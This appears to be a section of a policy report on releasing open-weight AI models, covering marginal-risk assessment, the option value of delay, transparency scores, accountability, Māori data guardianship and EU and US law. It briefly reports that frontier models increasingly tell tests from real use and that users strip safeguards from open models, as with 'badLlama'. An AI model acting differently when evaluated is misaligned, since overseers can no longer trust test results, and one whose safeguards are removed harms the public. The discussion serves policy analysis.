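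A developer could also exploit the method. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a company whose next model would add too much risk can reach the same level of risk through several smaller upgrades, each of which passes. If ten companies do this at once and each adds 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by about 10%, although none of them has done anything that looks reckless.

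One reader of the post replied that dangers can overlap. The reader imagined developers who each had an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI, and assumed a 90% chance that the first such AI would cause a catastrophe. With two developers the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.3%. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, and could cite that in its defence. But the example also supports the critics, because an accurate assessment of the third developer's marginal risk would not show that the total risk is intolerable.

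The problem affects closed models too. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to rivals' models in their safety policies when judging risk. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI's policy allowed something similar but committed the company to staying more protective than the rival. These policies rest on the assumption that an additional weakly protected model makes little difference once one already exists.

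That holds only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Accidents are different, since a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice does more harm when more people use it. Open models make weak protection especially common, because users can remove the models' safeguards. Publishing an open model could therefore lead closed developers to relax their own protections, and an assessment of the open model alone would miss that risk.

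Williams and colleagues compare the companies' reasoning to a defence in asbestos cases. Suppose someone has worked in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two of them was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because accepting the excuse would leave nobody responsible.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models now available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use and recommends that they specify it. A fixed baseline shows how far the total risk has risen. But it can mislead somebody deciding about a single release, because withholding a new model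 does not reduce the risk from models already available. A government would need the post-AI baseline to judge the release and the pre-AI baseline to judge whether its policy is working.

Another remedy is to limit the total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples from other industries. US aviation guidance set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable. European transport rules require a new system to be no more dangerous than existing ones. This is also a comparison with a baseline, but it permits no increase in risk.

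The first *International AI Safety Report* likewise called for companies or regulators to set a tolerable level of risk before using marginal assessments. This is difficult because nobody can measure how many catastrophes AI causes per million uses, whereas aviation regulators have decades of accident records. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, which helps explain why companies use it despite the objection.

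### The value of waiting

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a developer that waits keeps the choice of whether to release them. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value". A hypothetical example shows how large it can be.

Suppose publishing a model would bring society a benefit B in each of two periods, but there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it at any time causes harm of 30B. If the developer publishes it now, the expected benefit is 2B and the expected harm is 5% of 30B, or 1.5B. The net expected benefit is 0.5B, compared with zero for never publishing, so a simple comparison of expected benefit and harm favours release.

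But suppose the developer can wait for one period, learn whether the model is dangerous, and publish it only if it is safe. Society then loses the first period's benefit but has a 95% chance of receiving the second period's, for an expected value of 0.95B. This is almost twice the expected value of releasing now, because waiting avoids the harm altogether.

The comparison can change if a similar open model is already public. Suppose criminals can already get most of what they need from it, so the new model would add only 30% as much harm. The expected harm falls to 0.45B, and releasing now is better. However, honest users may also get most of what they need from the existing model. If the added benefit also falls to 30% of its original level, all the values shrink in the same proportion and waiting is better again.

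| Situation | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| No similar open model exists | 2B − 1.5B = 0.5B | 0.95B |
| A similar open model cuts the added harm to 30% | 2B − 0.45B = 1.55B | 0.95B |
| It also cuts the added benefit to 30% | 0.6B − 0.45B = 0.15B | 0.285B |

People who argue that a release is harmless because comparable models exist must therefore explain what the release would still contribute. The harm and the benefit may not shrink equally. A new model might be no better than existing ones at hacking but much better at translating a neglected language. With the harm at 30%, releasing now is better as long as more than about 43% of the benefit remains.

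The example depends most on the assumption that waiting reveals whether a model is dangerous. If the delay exposed only half of dangerous models, the developer would sometimes publish a dangerous one anyway, and waiting would be worth only 0.225B. In the first situation, waiting is the better choice only if it exposes more than about 69% of dangerous models.

In practice, delaying a model's release may not settle whether it is dangerous. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some evaluations make safeguards look more durable than they are. A developer can learn more by trying to misuse its own model before release, as an attacker would afterwards. Even so, nine months of staged release did not establish whether GPT-2 was dangerous.

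Some of the other assumptions favour immediate release. In the example, society gets nothing from the model during the wait, though in practice the developer could offer it as a hosted service. The harm is also 30B no matter when the model is released, though defenders might use the delay to prepare. The calculation also treats a 5% chance of losing 30B the same as a certain loss of 1.5B, but anyone who would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe has more reason to wait.

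The 5% chance of danger is the most artificial figure. With no similar model available, immediate release is the best choice if the chance of danger is below about 3.4%, and it is worse than never publishing if the chance is above about 6.7%. No existing test could reliably distinguish a 3% chance from a 7% chance. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to such uncertain decisions, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. The arithmetic shows why waiting can be valuable, but the decision about a real model may depend on which side has to prove its estimate of the danger.

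### When delay is also irreversible

In the example, waiting is only a temporary loss, because the developer can publish the model later and society then gets the full benefit of the second period. Supporters of open release reply that the opportunity may have passed by then. While developers delay open release, businesses build their products around a few closed providers, and governments write rules for the kind of AI those providers sell. AI Frontiers says that customs based mainly on closed developers' practices already influence what legislators and courts consider reasonable care. A company that publishes weights cannot monitor its users in the customary way, so it may breach standards that were designed without considering companies like it.

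The result would change if customers' habits and contracts left only half the benefit available in the second period. Waiting would then be worth 0.475B, slightly less than the 0.5B from releasing now.

The evidence that markets settle so firmly is mixed. OpenRouter's customers moved heavily towards open models between 2025 and 2026, though they can switch unusually easily. The first *International AI Safety Report* warned that open release could itself entrench a developer, and cited the widespread use of Meta's Llama as an emerging industry standard. But developers were soon adapting Alibaba's Qwen more often than Llama. Laws and technical standards probably change more slowly than software.

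The two kinds of irreversibility also differ in degree. A government can break up a dominant company, fund an open alternative or require the company to open its systems, even if this is slow and expensive, but it cannot recall published weights. Delaying a release by a few weeks for testing is unlikely to permanently determine a market's structure, but always keeping open models a year behind might, because closed providers would have the advantage every year.

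### Electricity or uranium?

AI Frontiers compares AI to speech, groceries, electricity and the web, which nobody would restrict without specific and compelling evidence of harm. It argues that others besides developers can help prevent misuse. Banks can block fraudulent payments, security companies can repair software, and firms that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious customers. If these defences work, a dangerous answer from a model need not lead to a disaster, and withholding the model to prevent one may sacrifice many of its benefits.

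*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the comparison between AI and electricity is inadequate. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang became Meta's AI chief later in 2025. They compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which also has peaceful uses and can cause mass destruction. They argue that states that disagree about almost everything else share an interest in keeping such capabilities from terrorists.

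Their strategy includes controlling advanced chips, protecting the weights of the most capable models from theft, and having AI companies detect and block malicious use. Publishing the weights of a model that could help make a weapon would defeat the last two measures. The strategy is therefore incompatible with promising to publish future models whose abilities are not yet known, but it allows the publication of a model that turns out to be harmless.

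Comparing AI to electricity or uranium assumes part of the answer. People who think of AI as a utility will expect the government to justify restrictions, while those who think of it as a weapon will expect the developer to justify release. Neither comparison fits well. Unlike electricity, a language model could give a user instructions for causing a pandemic. Uranium is scarce and hard to process, whereas anyone can copy a file of weights, and far more people have a peaceful use for a language model than for uranium.

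The argument for nonproliferation is also weaker when only some countries adopt it. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues therefore depends on cooperation between rival states, and the leading open models now come from China.

AI Frontiers argues that officials should weigh proven risks against benefits, but the clearest proof that an open model is dangerous is the harm people do with it after release, when officials can no longer restrict the copies people already have. Its proposal for outside evaluations before release would help only if officials were willing to act on a test result before anyone was harmed. AI Frontiers also wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, a claim that the hacking tests of 2026 have made hard to defend.

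The two rules would have applied differently to the release of GLM-5.3. Under the rule AI Frontiers proposes, opponents of the release would have had to show that the model's hacking ability posed an unacceptable risk and that no less burdensome measure, such as patching software faster, would have been enough. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat the same ability as a reason to secure the weights until someone had shown that terrorists could not exploit it. Anthropic's findings came after the release, too late to inform a decision under either rule.

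## Which other values does openness serve, and which does it cost?

A government that favours publishing models by default needs to know what that default protects. If openness is only a means to other ends, such as transparency or democratic control, withholding a model's weights sacrifices little when another policy would achieve those ends just as well.

Long before anyone published a language model, campaigners for open software disagreed about whether openness was a principle or a means to other ends. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) describes how the free software movement defended users' freedoms as a matter of principle, a political stance that put companies off. Others coined the term "open source" to promote the same practices without the politics, partly because they could help a business make money.

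Paris and colleagues also studied how scholars use the word "open". They identified 98 concepts, from open access publishing to open surgery, in 224,123 article abstracts. Scholars defined these by the properties of the open thing, the actions it allows, or the effects people want from it. For an open-weight model, being downloadable by anyone is a property, inspecting the model is an action, and transparency is a hoped-for effect. Publishing the weights guarantees that anyone can download the model and makes some of the actions possible for people with the right skills and hardware, but it may not produce transparency.

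Nobel and colleagues treat openness purely as a means. The best objection to this view appeals to freedom. Being free to run, study and alter a program without asking permission seems worth having even for someone who never does so, much as the right to leave a country matters to people who stay. But the people whose writing, photographs or recordings went into a model can also claim a right to control what others do with that work. When the two claims conflict, anyone who values freedom for its own sake still has to decide whose freedom comes first, and the effects of openness are relevant to that decision.

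### Transparency and the missing training data

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) defines transparency as public access to information, and openness as public access to at least a model's weights. A company can provide either without the other.

An outsider with a model's weights can test the model and examine its internal calculations, but can't learn from the weights where the training data came from, what the people who labelled it earned, how much electricity the training used, or what customers now do with the model. Nobody can recover all the training data from the weights. Nobel and colleagues describe training as a kind of compression that permanently discards information, and compare recovering the data to working out a recipe from a finished cake. A language model's frequent use of the word "delve" may come from Nigerian English in its training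 data, but outsiders can only make an educated guess.

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had replaced many of the questions and made others stricter. The five companies that published their main model's weights scored higher on average than the eight that did not. But IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30 or less. Writer, which sells AI to businesses and keeps its main model closed, scored 72, more than any open developer except IBM.

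The table gives the percentage of questions on each topic that five of the companies answered adequately.

| Topic | IBM Granite 3.3 (open) | Writer Palmyra X5 (closed) | Anthropic Claude 4 (closed) | DeepSeek-R1 (open) | Meta Llama 4 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 100 | 58 | 25 | 17 | 33 |
| Size, contents and availability of the data | 100 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
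| Computing power, energy and emissions | 100 | 100 | 0 | 44 | 22 |
| Design of the model | 100 | 75 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| Risks and how the company tested them | 100 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| How people use the model | 80 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring after release | 100 | 86 | 57 | 0 | 29 |

DeepSeek and Meta disclosed more than Anthropic about how they built their models, while Anthropic disclosed more about risks and use. For instance, Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude. A developer cannot analyze conversations with copies of its model that people run on their own machines.

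DeepSeek and Meta each earned only one point for disclosing the contents of their training data, and they earned it by stating how much data there was. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points on that topic. Open-weight developers therefore usually reveal little more than closed ones about whether they trained a model on stolen books or private photographs.

The scores measure disclosure, which can differ from what the public learns. A company could earn some points by admitting that it lacked information and naming who had it. IBM and Writer said they knew too little about how their business customers used their models. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index tended to score higher. IBM, Writer and Meta prepared their own, while the researchers had to collect the information on Anthropic and DeepSeek themselves. Differences in effort may explain part of DeepSeek's low score,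 but they do not explain Meta's low score.

Outside audits can also make a closed model more transparent in some respects. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose main models were closed, named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks, while Meta and Alibaba did not. An auditor working inside a company could examine training data and usage records that downloading the weights does not reveal.

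Supporters of open weights can reply that documentation is a company's account of itself, and that an auditor hired by the company has a reason to be lenient. Someone with the weights can at least check the claims about the model's behaviour, which is a good reason to want weights as well as documents. Only IBM and AI21 Labs, both open developers, released the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests of their models' capabilities. None of the 13 companies reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and any overlap might have inflated its results.

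Some supporters also want developers to release more than weights. In *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, written for the think tank New America, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) argue that greater openness helps the public hold developers to account. They count information about data sources, the threats a developer foresees and who made the technical decisions as part of openness. By that standard, Llama 4 is not very open. Their argument supports disclosing such information by default, which a closed developer could largely do, more than it supports publishing weights by default.

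### Who answers for harm?

Nobel and colleagues divide accountability into two parts. People must be able to examine and correct what an AI system does, and someone must be responsible when it causes harm. Publishing a model's weights can help people examine and correct it, but can also make it harder to hold someone responsible for harm.

Their example of a failure to examine a system is COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit further crimes. COMPAS was closed, and the public learned of racial disparities in its predictions only after independent researchers obtained the predictions. The researchers needed the predictions for real defendants, which the source code alone would not have provided. Likewise, if a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, investigators need the car's records to find out whether a sensor failed or the software misclassified the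 person. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the copy holds any records that were kept.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign as a model passes from one party to the next. Suppose a developer publishes a general chatbot, and a volunteer fine-tunes it to refuse fewer medical questions. A software firm builds that version into an app, and a clinic offers the app to its patients. The app then recommends a dangerous dose to one of them.

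The developer, the volunteer, the firm and the clinic all contributed to the injury, and each can blame someone else. The developer can say that the volunteer changed the model and that the model's licence prohibited unsupervised medical advice. The volunteer gave the changed model away with no promises and may be anonymous. The firm relied on safety tests of the original model, and the clinic relied on the firm.

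If one company had trained the model, set its safeguards and run the app, it would have had the records and the power to correct the fault for every patient, and no other company to blame. Many closed models reach the public through other firms' products, so responsibility for them is divided too. But the original provider still runs the model and can see which version was used, what it produced and which customer's account sent the question.

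Contracts do not solve the problem for open models. All 13 companies in the index publish terms of use and a list of prohibited uses. Wan and colleagues note that such terms specify how liability passes between developers, deployers and users, which can help a developer defend itself in court. But a developer that cannot see how people use its model has little chance of enforcing the prohibitions. Nobel and colleagues think "badLlama", a version of Llama with all its safeguards removed, plausibly broke Meta's licence. Meta might sue whoever made it, but a lawsuit would not remove the copies.

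Supporters of open models can argue strongly that openness can make it easier to find out what went wrong, even though it complicates the question of who should pay. A patient injured by a hosted model depends on the provider for the records, and the provider may since have changed or retired the model. With open weights, the patient's expert could put the same question to the same version hundreds of times, and could compare the volunteer's version with the original to see whether the fine-tuning caused the dangerous answer.

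The clinic and the firm could make that question much easier to answer by recording which model they used, who had modified it and what output patients received. Trivedi and Meysenburg advise policymakers against imposing broad liability on developers for harm that others cause with their models. Following this advice would protect the volunteer, who could never afford the damages, but it would equally protect a company like Meta, which is far more able to test its models before publishing them.

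### Four kinds of democratisation

Companies often say that publishing a model "democratises" AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that people use the word for four different aims: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, spreading the profits, and giving more people influence over decisions about it. Open weights serve some of these aims much more than others.

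Open weights widen use because people can run a model without the developer's permission, and competition between hosting companies lowers the price of using it. Seger and colleagues also list simple interfaces, help with setting up the tools and better internet access as ways to widen use. A free chatbot from a closed provider may be more useful than a file of weights to someone without technical skills.

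A model can also benefit many people even if few have access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI drug-discovery tool that relatively few researchers need and that others could easily adapt to find new poisons. If those researchers used it under controlled conditions, everyone could still have the medicines.

The case is strongest for development. Anyone can adapt an open-weight model to a language or trade that its developer ignored. Stability AI's former chief executive, Emad Mostaque, gave this as a reason for publishing Stable Diffusion, saying that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam besides the Vietnamese. But sharing models is only one of five methods that Seger and colleagues describe, along with access to computing power, coordination of joint projects, education, and tools for people who cannot program. BLOOM's volunteers needed French government funding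 and an organiser, Hugging Face, to produce a model that worked in 46 languages.

Open weights affect profits only indirectly. They can move money from a developer to its customers, or to the companies that host its models, but they don't direct any of it to people who lose their jobs to AI or whose work trained it. Seger and colleagues discuss taxes, payments to the creators of training data, and a "windfall clause" as ways to share profits. A company that adopted the clause would have to give away part of any year's profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Publishing weights could leave less to share, because competition would reduce the profits.

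The fourth aim, democratic governance, is about who decides. When Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, one company made a choice that affected billions of people, including those whose faces later appeared in fake sexual images. Mostaque justified publication by warning against letting "a centralised, unelected entity" control such a powerful technology, but Stability AI was also unelected. Seger and colleagues fear that competition pushes companies into such reckless decisions, and compare them to the BP cost-cutting that led to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

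Seger and colleagues conclude that democratic governance takes precedence over the other three aims: wider use, development and profits. These are good only if they match the interests and values of the people they affect, and those people might prefer to restrict a dangerous model, as they restrict some medicines. The public could decide through legislatures and existing standards bodies, or through citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of people hears from experts before making recommendations. Meta has run assemblies of this kind on other questions. Open consultations have a weaker claim to represent the public because participants select themselves.

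Supporters of open release can answer that a company that withholds its weights also decides alone. OpenAI did not ask the public before it withheld GPT-3's weights. The objection therefore applies to both choices, but publication is permanent, so a company that waits leaves the public more opportunity to decide.

A second answer, which Seger and colleagues would find harder to rebut, is that majorities sometimes vote to restrict things that minorities need, and that many people live under governments that hold no fair votes. An activist in an authoritarian state gains more from a model that officials cannot switch off than from a national consultation on AI. Democracies normally protect some freedoms, such as the freedom to publish, from the majority. Seger and colleagues count constitutional protections for individuals and minorities among democratic processes, but do not say whether those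 protections should cover publishing a model. Someone who thinks they should cover it could accept majority rule over most AI policy and still want courts to strike down a ban on open weights.

Every method of democratic governance also has limited reach across borders. A French assembly could not bind the Chinese developer Moonshot, yet a model published in China is available in France the same day.

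### Consent, privacy and copyright

A person might agree to let a hospital use a medical scan for research and later change their mind. The hospital can delete the scan if it has only stored it, but deletion is much harder once a company has trained a model on it. Nobel and colleagues note that a developer cannot simply "untrain" a model and may have to retrain it from scratch.

The developer of a closed model could do that, or at least block answers that reveal the information. A developer can do neither to copies that people have downloaded, so releasing the weights makes a mistake about consent permanent. The danger is greatest when a model has memorised its training data, because a user may be able to make it repeat a passage. GLM-5.3 had memorised some of the open source code in Irregular's tests.

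Closed developers do not necessarily use the control they have. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Alibaba and xAI did not explain in their privacy policies whether or how a request to delete a user's data would affect training data.

Publishing training data would help people discover whether a model had used their work, but it can also violate their privacy. Nobel and colleagues cite a 2023 Stanford investigation that found images of child abuse in data used to train image generators. The researchers could search that dataset because its creators had published it as a list of links to pictures on the web. Other people had been finding the images through the same list. Keeping the dataset closed would have spread the images less, but the public might never have known that companies were training on them.

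Copyright gives developers a further reason for secrecy. Wan and colleagues think lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and mention that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one brought by authors. Publishing a full list of sources helps a developer's critics, but also anyone who wants to sue it. Strict openness can also conflict with paying creators. A newspaper that licenses its archive to an AI company will rarely let the company give it away, so a developer that promises to publish all its data may have to do without licensed material.

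### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows that a community might reject open release for reasons other than safety or profit. It is a charity that belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, according to the national public broadcaster RNZ (2024). Te Hiku collects recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language, and uses them to build tools such as Rongo, an app that teaches pronunciation, and Kaituhi, which transcribes speech.

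Te Hiku Media offers these tools under licences named after kaitiakitanga, or guardianship. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers a service that lets other programs use Te Hiku's language models. It describes Te Hiku as protecting the data, the models derived from them and the tools built on both. People may have access if their intentions fit Māori customs and values, but they may not use the service for surveillance or tracking, or to build their own collections of Māori text. The licence for Kaituhi also forbids using that tool to build Māori datasets or language models.

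An open licence gives everyone the same permission to use the data. Te Hiku accepts that public tools and data are important, but points out that most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from them. A company with engineers and data centres can turn the recordings into a product, while the families who made them cannot, so the company would gain more from the same access. Te Hiku also argues that colonisation has already held back Māori innovation, and that simply opening its data would let Māori be "colonised digitally".

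Other Māori technologists make similar arguments. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that Amber Craig wants data to stay in Māori hands, because its value leaves the community when companies that "don't care about us" take it. Craig says Māori tradition treats information as a living treasure that people look after but do not own. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) quotes Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, as saying, "There is no artificial intelligence without Indigenous data." That is an exaggeration for AI in general, but training a good Māori speech model requires recordings of people speaking Māori.

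Te Hiku also limits its own use of the recordings that Rongo users share. It acts as guardian of the recordings and promises to use them only in ways that fit its licence and help to revive the language. In 2024, RNZ announced similar conditions for the use of archive recordings, including no financial gain and no reuse beyond what the parties had agreed.

The strongest objection is that the licence excludes legitimate users as well as exploitative ones. A linguist compiling a public dictionary, a hospital that wants to transcribe its Māori patients' speech, or a young Māori programmer building a rival tool would each need permission. A language with few speakers might also benefit if every phone maker could support it without negotiating. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* partly addresses this objection by inviting requests and giving priority to Indigenous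 communities and those who support them. But applicants depend on the judgement of Te Hiku, which calls the licence a "living" document that it will change as it sees fit. A business might hesitate to build a product on terms that could change.

It is also unclear who may make decisions on behalf of a language's speakers. Te Hiku belongs to five tribes, but people speak Māori throughout the country. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in data and technology, has proposed five new licences based on Te Hiku's, and complains that discussions of Māori data have usually ignored traditional Māori models of property. Several Māori bodies might therefore claim authority over the same recording. Any form of collective control faces this problem, though open release would resolve it only by giving none of them authority.

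A licence also binds only people who get the data from Te Hiku. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model, on audio from the web and published its weights in 2022. Whisper can transcribe Māori, and no guardian can now attach conditions to its use. The release depended on OpenAI deciding for itself that it could use other people's speech.

Te Hiku's licence does not count as open source, because an open source licence may not discriminate between people or purposes. Nobel and colleagues find that Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 breaks the same two rules. The open source definition excludes both licences, although Meta's restriction protects a very large company from its biggest rivals and Te Hiku's protects a small community from very large companies. Mozilla, a longtime advocate of open source, nonetheless opens the September 2026 edition of its report on open AI by praising the Māori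 project, which it values because the community owns what it has built. That kind of ownership is closer to the independence supporters of open weights want than to free access for everyone.

### Defaults with exceptions

Indigenous researchers have turned concerns like Te Hiku's into general guidance. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network that promotes Indigenous control of data, published the CARE principles:

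- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should benefit from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** they should govern data about their people, lands and knowledge.
- **Responsibility:** those who use the data should show how they support Indigenous self-determination.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous people's rights and wellbeing should be the main concern at every stage.

The alliance meant CARE to complement FAIR, an earlier set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE also covers who benefits from the data and who may refuse its use. Te Hiku's licence applies the second CARE principle by making Te Hiku the guardian of both the recordings and the models. The CARE principles give no guidance for disagreements within a community, and they are hard to apply to a model trained on billions of web pages from thousands of communities.

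The European Union has a different rule for the research it funds. Scientists should make their data "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". They publish by default, but they may withhold data to protect privacy, security, intellectual property or other legitimate interests, and must give the reason in a data management plan. A medical team might publish its methods and summary statistics but let only approved researchers see patients' records.

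A similar rule for AI would require developers to give a reason for each component they withheld. A company might then have to publish its training code and a description of its data even if it had good reason to keep the weights private. The rule would not settle the main dispute, because people disagree about what is "necessary". Moonshot and Anthropic could both claim to follow it. The rule works better for research data than it might for frontier models, partly because a public funder reads the plan and can withhold money from a team that gives poor reasons.

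The European rule and the CARE principles also place the burden of proof differently. Under the European rule, openness is the default and whoever withholds data is expected to explain why, whereas under CARE a community is presumed to have authority over its data and outsiders are expected to explain why they should have them. A recording of a sacred ceremony would probably stay private under either. The outcome could differ for old radio interviews whose speakers died without leaving instructions, since the European rule would favour publishing them and CARE would leave the choice to the speakers' community.

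The table shows what publishing weights adds to each of the four values, with democratisation divided into its four senses. Supporters of open weights can fairly object to the last column, because most of the alternatives depend on a company's cooperation or a government's competence, while published weights keep working without either. This objection is a reason to pursue some of the alternatives alongside open weights, but it doesn't help with governance or control over data, where the problem is that publication is permanent.

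| Value | What open weights add | What they cost | What would serve the value better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders can test and examine the model itself | The developer loses sight of how people use it | Published information on data, energy and risks, with independent audits |
| Accountability | Experts can reproduce a failure and compare versions | Responsibility is spread among developers, modifiers and deployers | Records of versions and changes, logs for investigators, clear duties for each party |
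| Democratic use | People can run the model without permission, often cheaply | Harmful users gain the same access | Simple interfaces, internet access and affordable computing |
| Democratic development | Anyone with the skills can adapt the model | Modifiers can remove safeguards | Computing grants, training and coordinated public projects |
| Shared profits | Lower prices for customers, more business for hosting companies | Less profit to tax or share | Taxes, windfall clauses and payment for training data |
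| Democratic governance | Less dependence on a developer's later decisions | One company makes a choice the public cannot reverse | Legislation, standards and citizens' assemblies before release |
| Control over data | Users can keep their own data on their own machines | People whose data trained the model cannot withdraw it | Consent before training, licensed data and community guardianship |

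## How do governments treat open models in law and policy?

The European Union, the United States and China all let developers publish a model's weights by default, but they differ over what justifies an exception. EU law bases exceptions mainly on how much computing went into training the model. In 2024 the US government wanted evidence that open models made serious harm more likely, and it has since become more concerned with which country a model comes from. China's leaders encourage open release, but in October 2026 the government proposed export controls that might require some developers to get a licence before they publish.

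### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, meaning those that can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new one on the European market has had to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give businesses that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
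- publish a summary of the training material.

A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. The other two duties still apply because, according to the Act's preamble, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether they respected copyright.

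A second exemption in the Act covers complete AI systems released under an open licence. It excludes high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and prohibited uses. Openly licensed chatbots and image generators must still disclose that AI is involved.

The exemption for models ends at "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could spread widely because a model is so capable or so widely used. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission (2025), in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models*, gives a rough way to estimate the total:

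C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model processed in training. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights and processed about 15.6 trillion tokens in training. The estimate is therefore 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, nearly four times the threshold.

Developers of open and closed models have the same extra duties above the threshold. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is unusually harmless for its size, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Nobody needs a licence to publish in either case.

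Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could remove an open model from the developer's website but would not remove copies people had already downloaded. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act would mainly postpone the rules for high-risk systems and would not change the exemption for open models.

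The threshold is easy to calculate but only loosely related to danger. Distillation can give a small model abilities that would have taken far more computing to develop from scratch. The Act also puts most of its duties on the original developer. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the largest Llama 3.1, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations, far more than any volunteer could run, while removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models whose safeguards people can remove after release.

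### A benefit tied to the word "open"

The AI Act places lighter duties on developers of open-source models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The guidelines add that the developer may not charge for any of this. They rule out licences that permit only research or noncommercial use, forbid redistribution, or require large users to get a separate licence. A licence may require people to credit the developer and may include narrow safety terms that are proportionate and do not discriminate.

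Applying those conditions to five models described earlier gives the following results.

| Model | Main condition in the licence | Does the licence appear to qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Attribution (MIT licence) | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | Attribution (MIT licence) | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | No |
| Kimi K3 | Agreement with Moonshot for larger hosting companies | No |
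| Muse Spark Open | Separate licence above $20 million in monthly revenue | No |

DeepSeek kept R1's training data and training code private, so the model fails the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source but appears to meet the EU's. Moonshot published much the same components but misses the EU's open-source exemption because its license includes a revenue threshold. DeepSeek would lose the exemption if the EU required training data, and Moonshot and Meta might gain it if the EU allowed revenue thresholds. Each company therefore has a commercial reason to argue for a definition of "open source" that includes its own models.

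The exemption currently saves a developer only some paperwork, and models with systemic risk don't qualify for it, so the largest developers have little reason to relax their licences. They would have more reason if the label brought customers. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants European governments to favour European developers of open-weight models in their purchasing, to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Under such a rule, the definition would affect who wins public contracts.

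### The United States before 2026

The US telecommunications agency NTIA came closest to stating a general national presumption about open models in a July 2024 report, which President Biden had ordered the previous October. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that the government should restrict open weights or that it should never do so. It advised officials not to restrict publication for the time being, but to collect evidence of risks, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and restrict models if the evidence justified it.

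The presumption therefore favoured release, but evidence of danger could rebut it. NTIA also gave the government the job of looking for that evidence, which helps because outside critics cannot test a model before its release. But monitoring models already in use tends to reveal a danger only after people have downloaded the weights.

*Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's report, describes officials' fear that rival countries would use American open models for military and intelligence work, and so avoid some of the cost of the chips that US export controls denied them. NTIA called the added military risk unknown. It noted that hackers linked to foreign governments had used OpenAI's closed models, which suggested that adversaries might choose closed models even when open ones were available. It also saw a benefit in open American weights, because countries that could use them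 might be less inclined to adopt a rival's.

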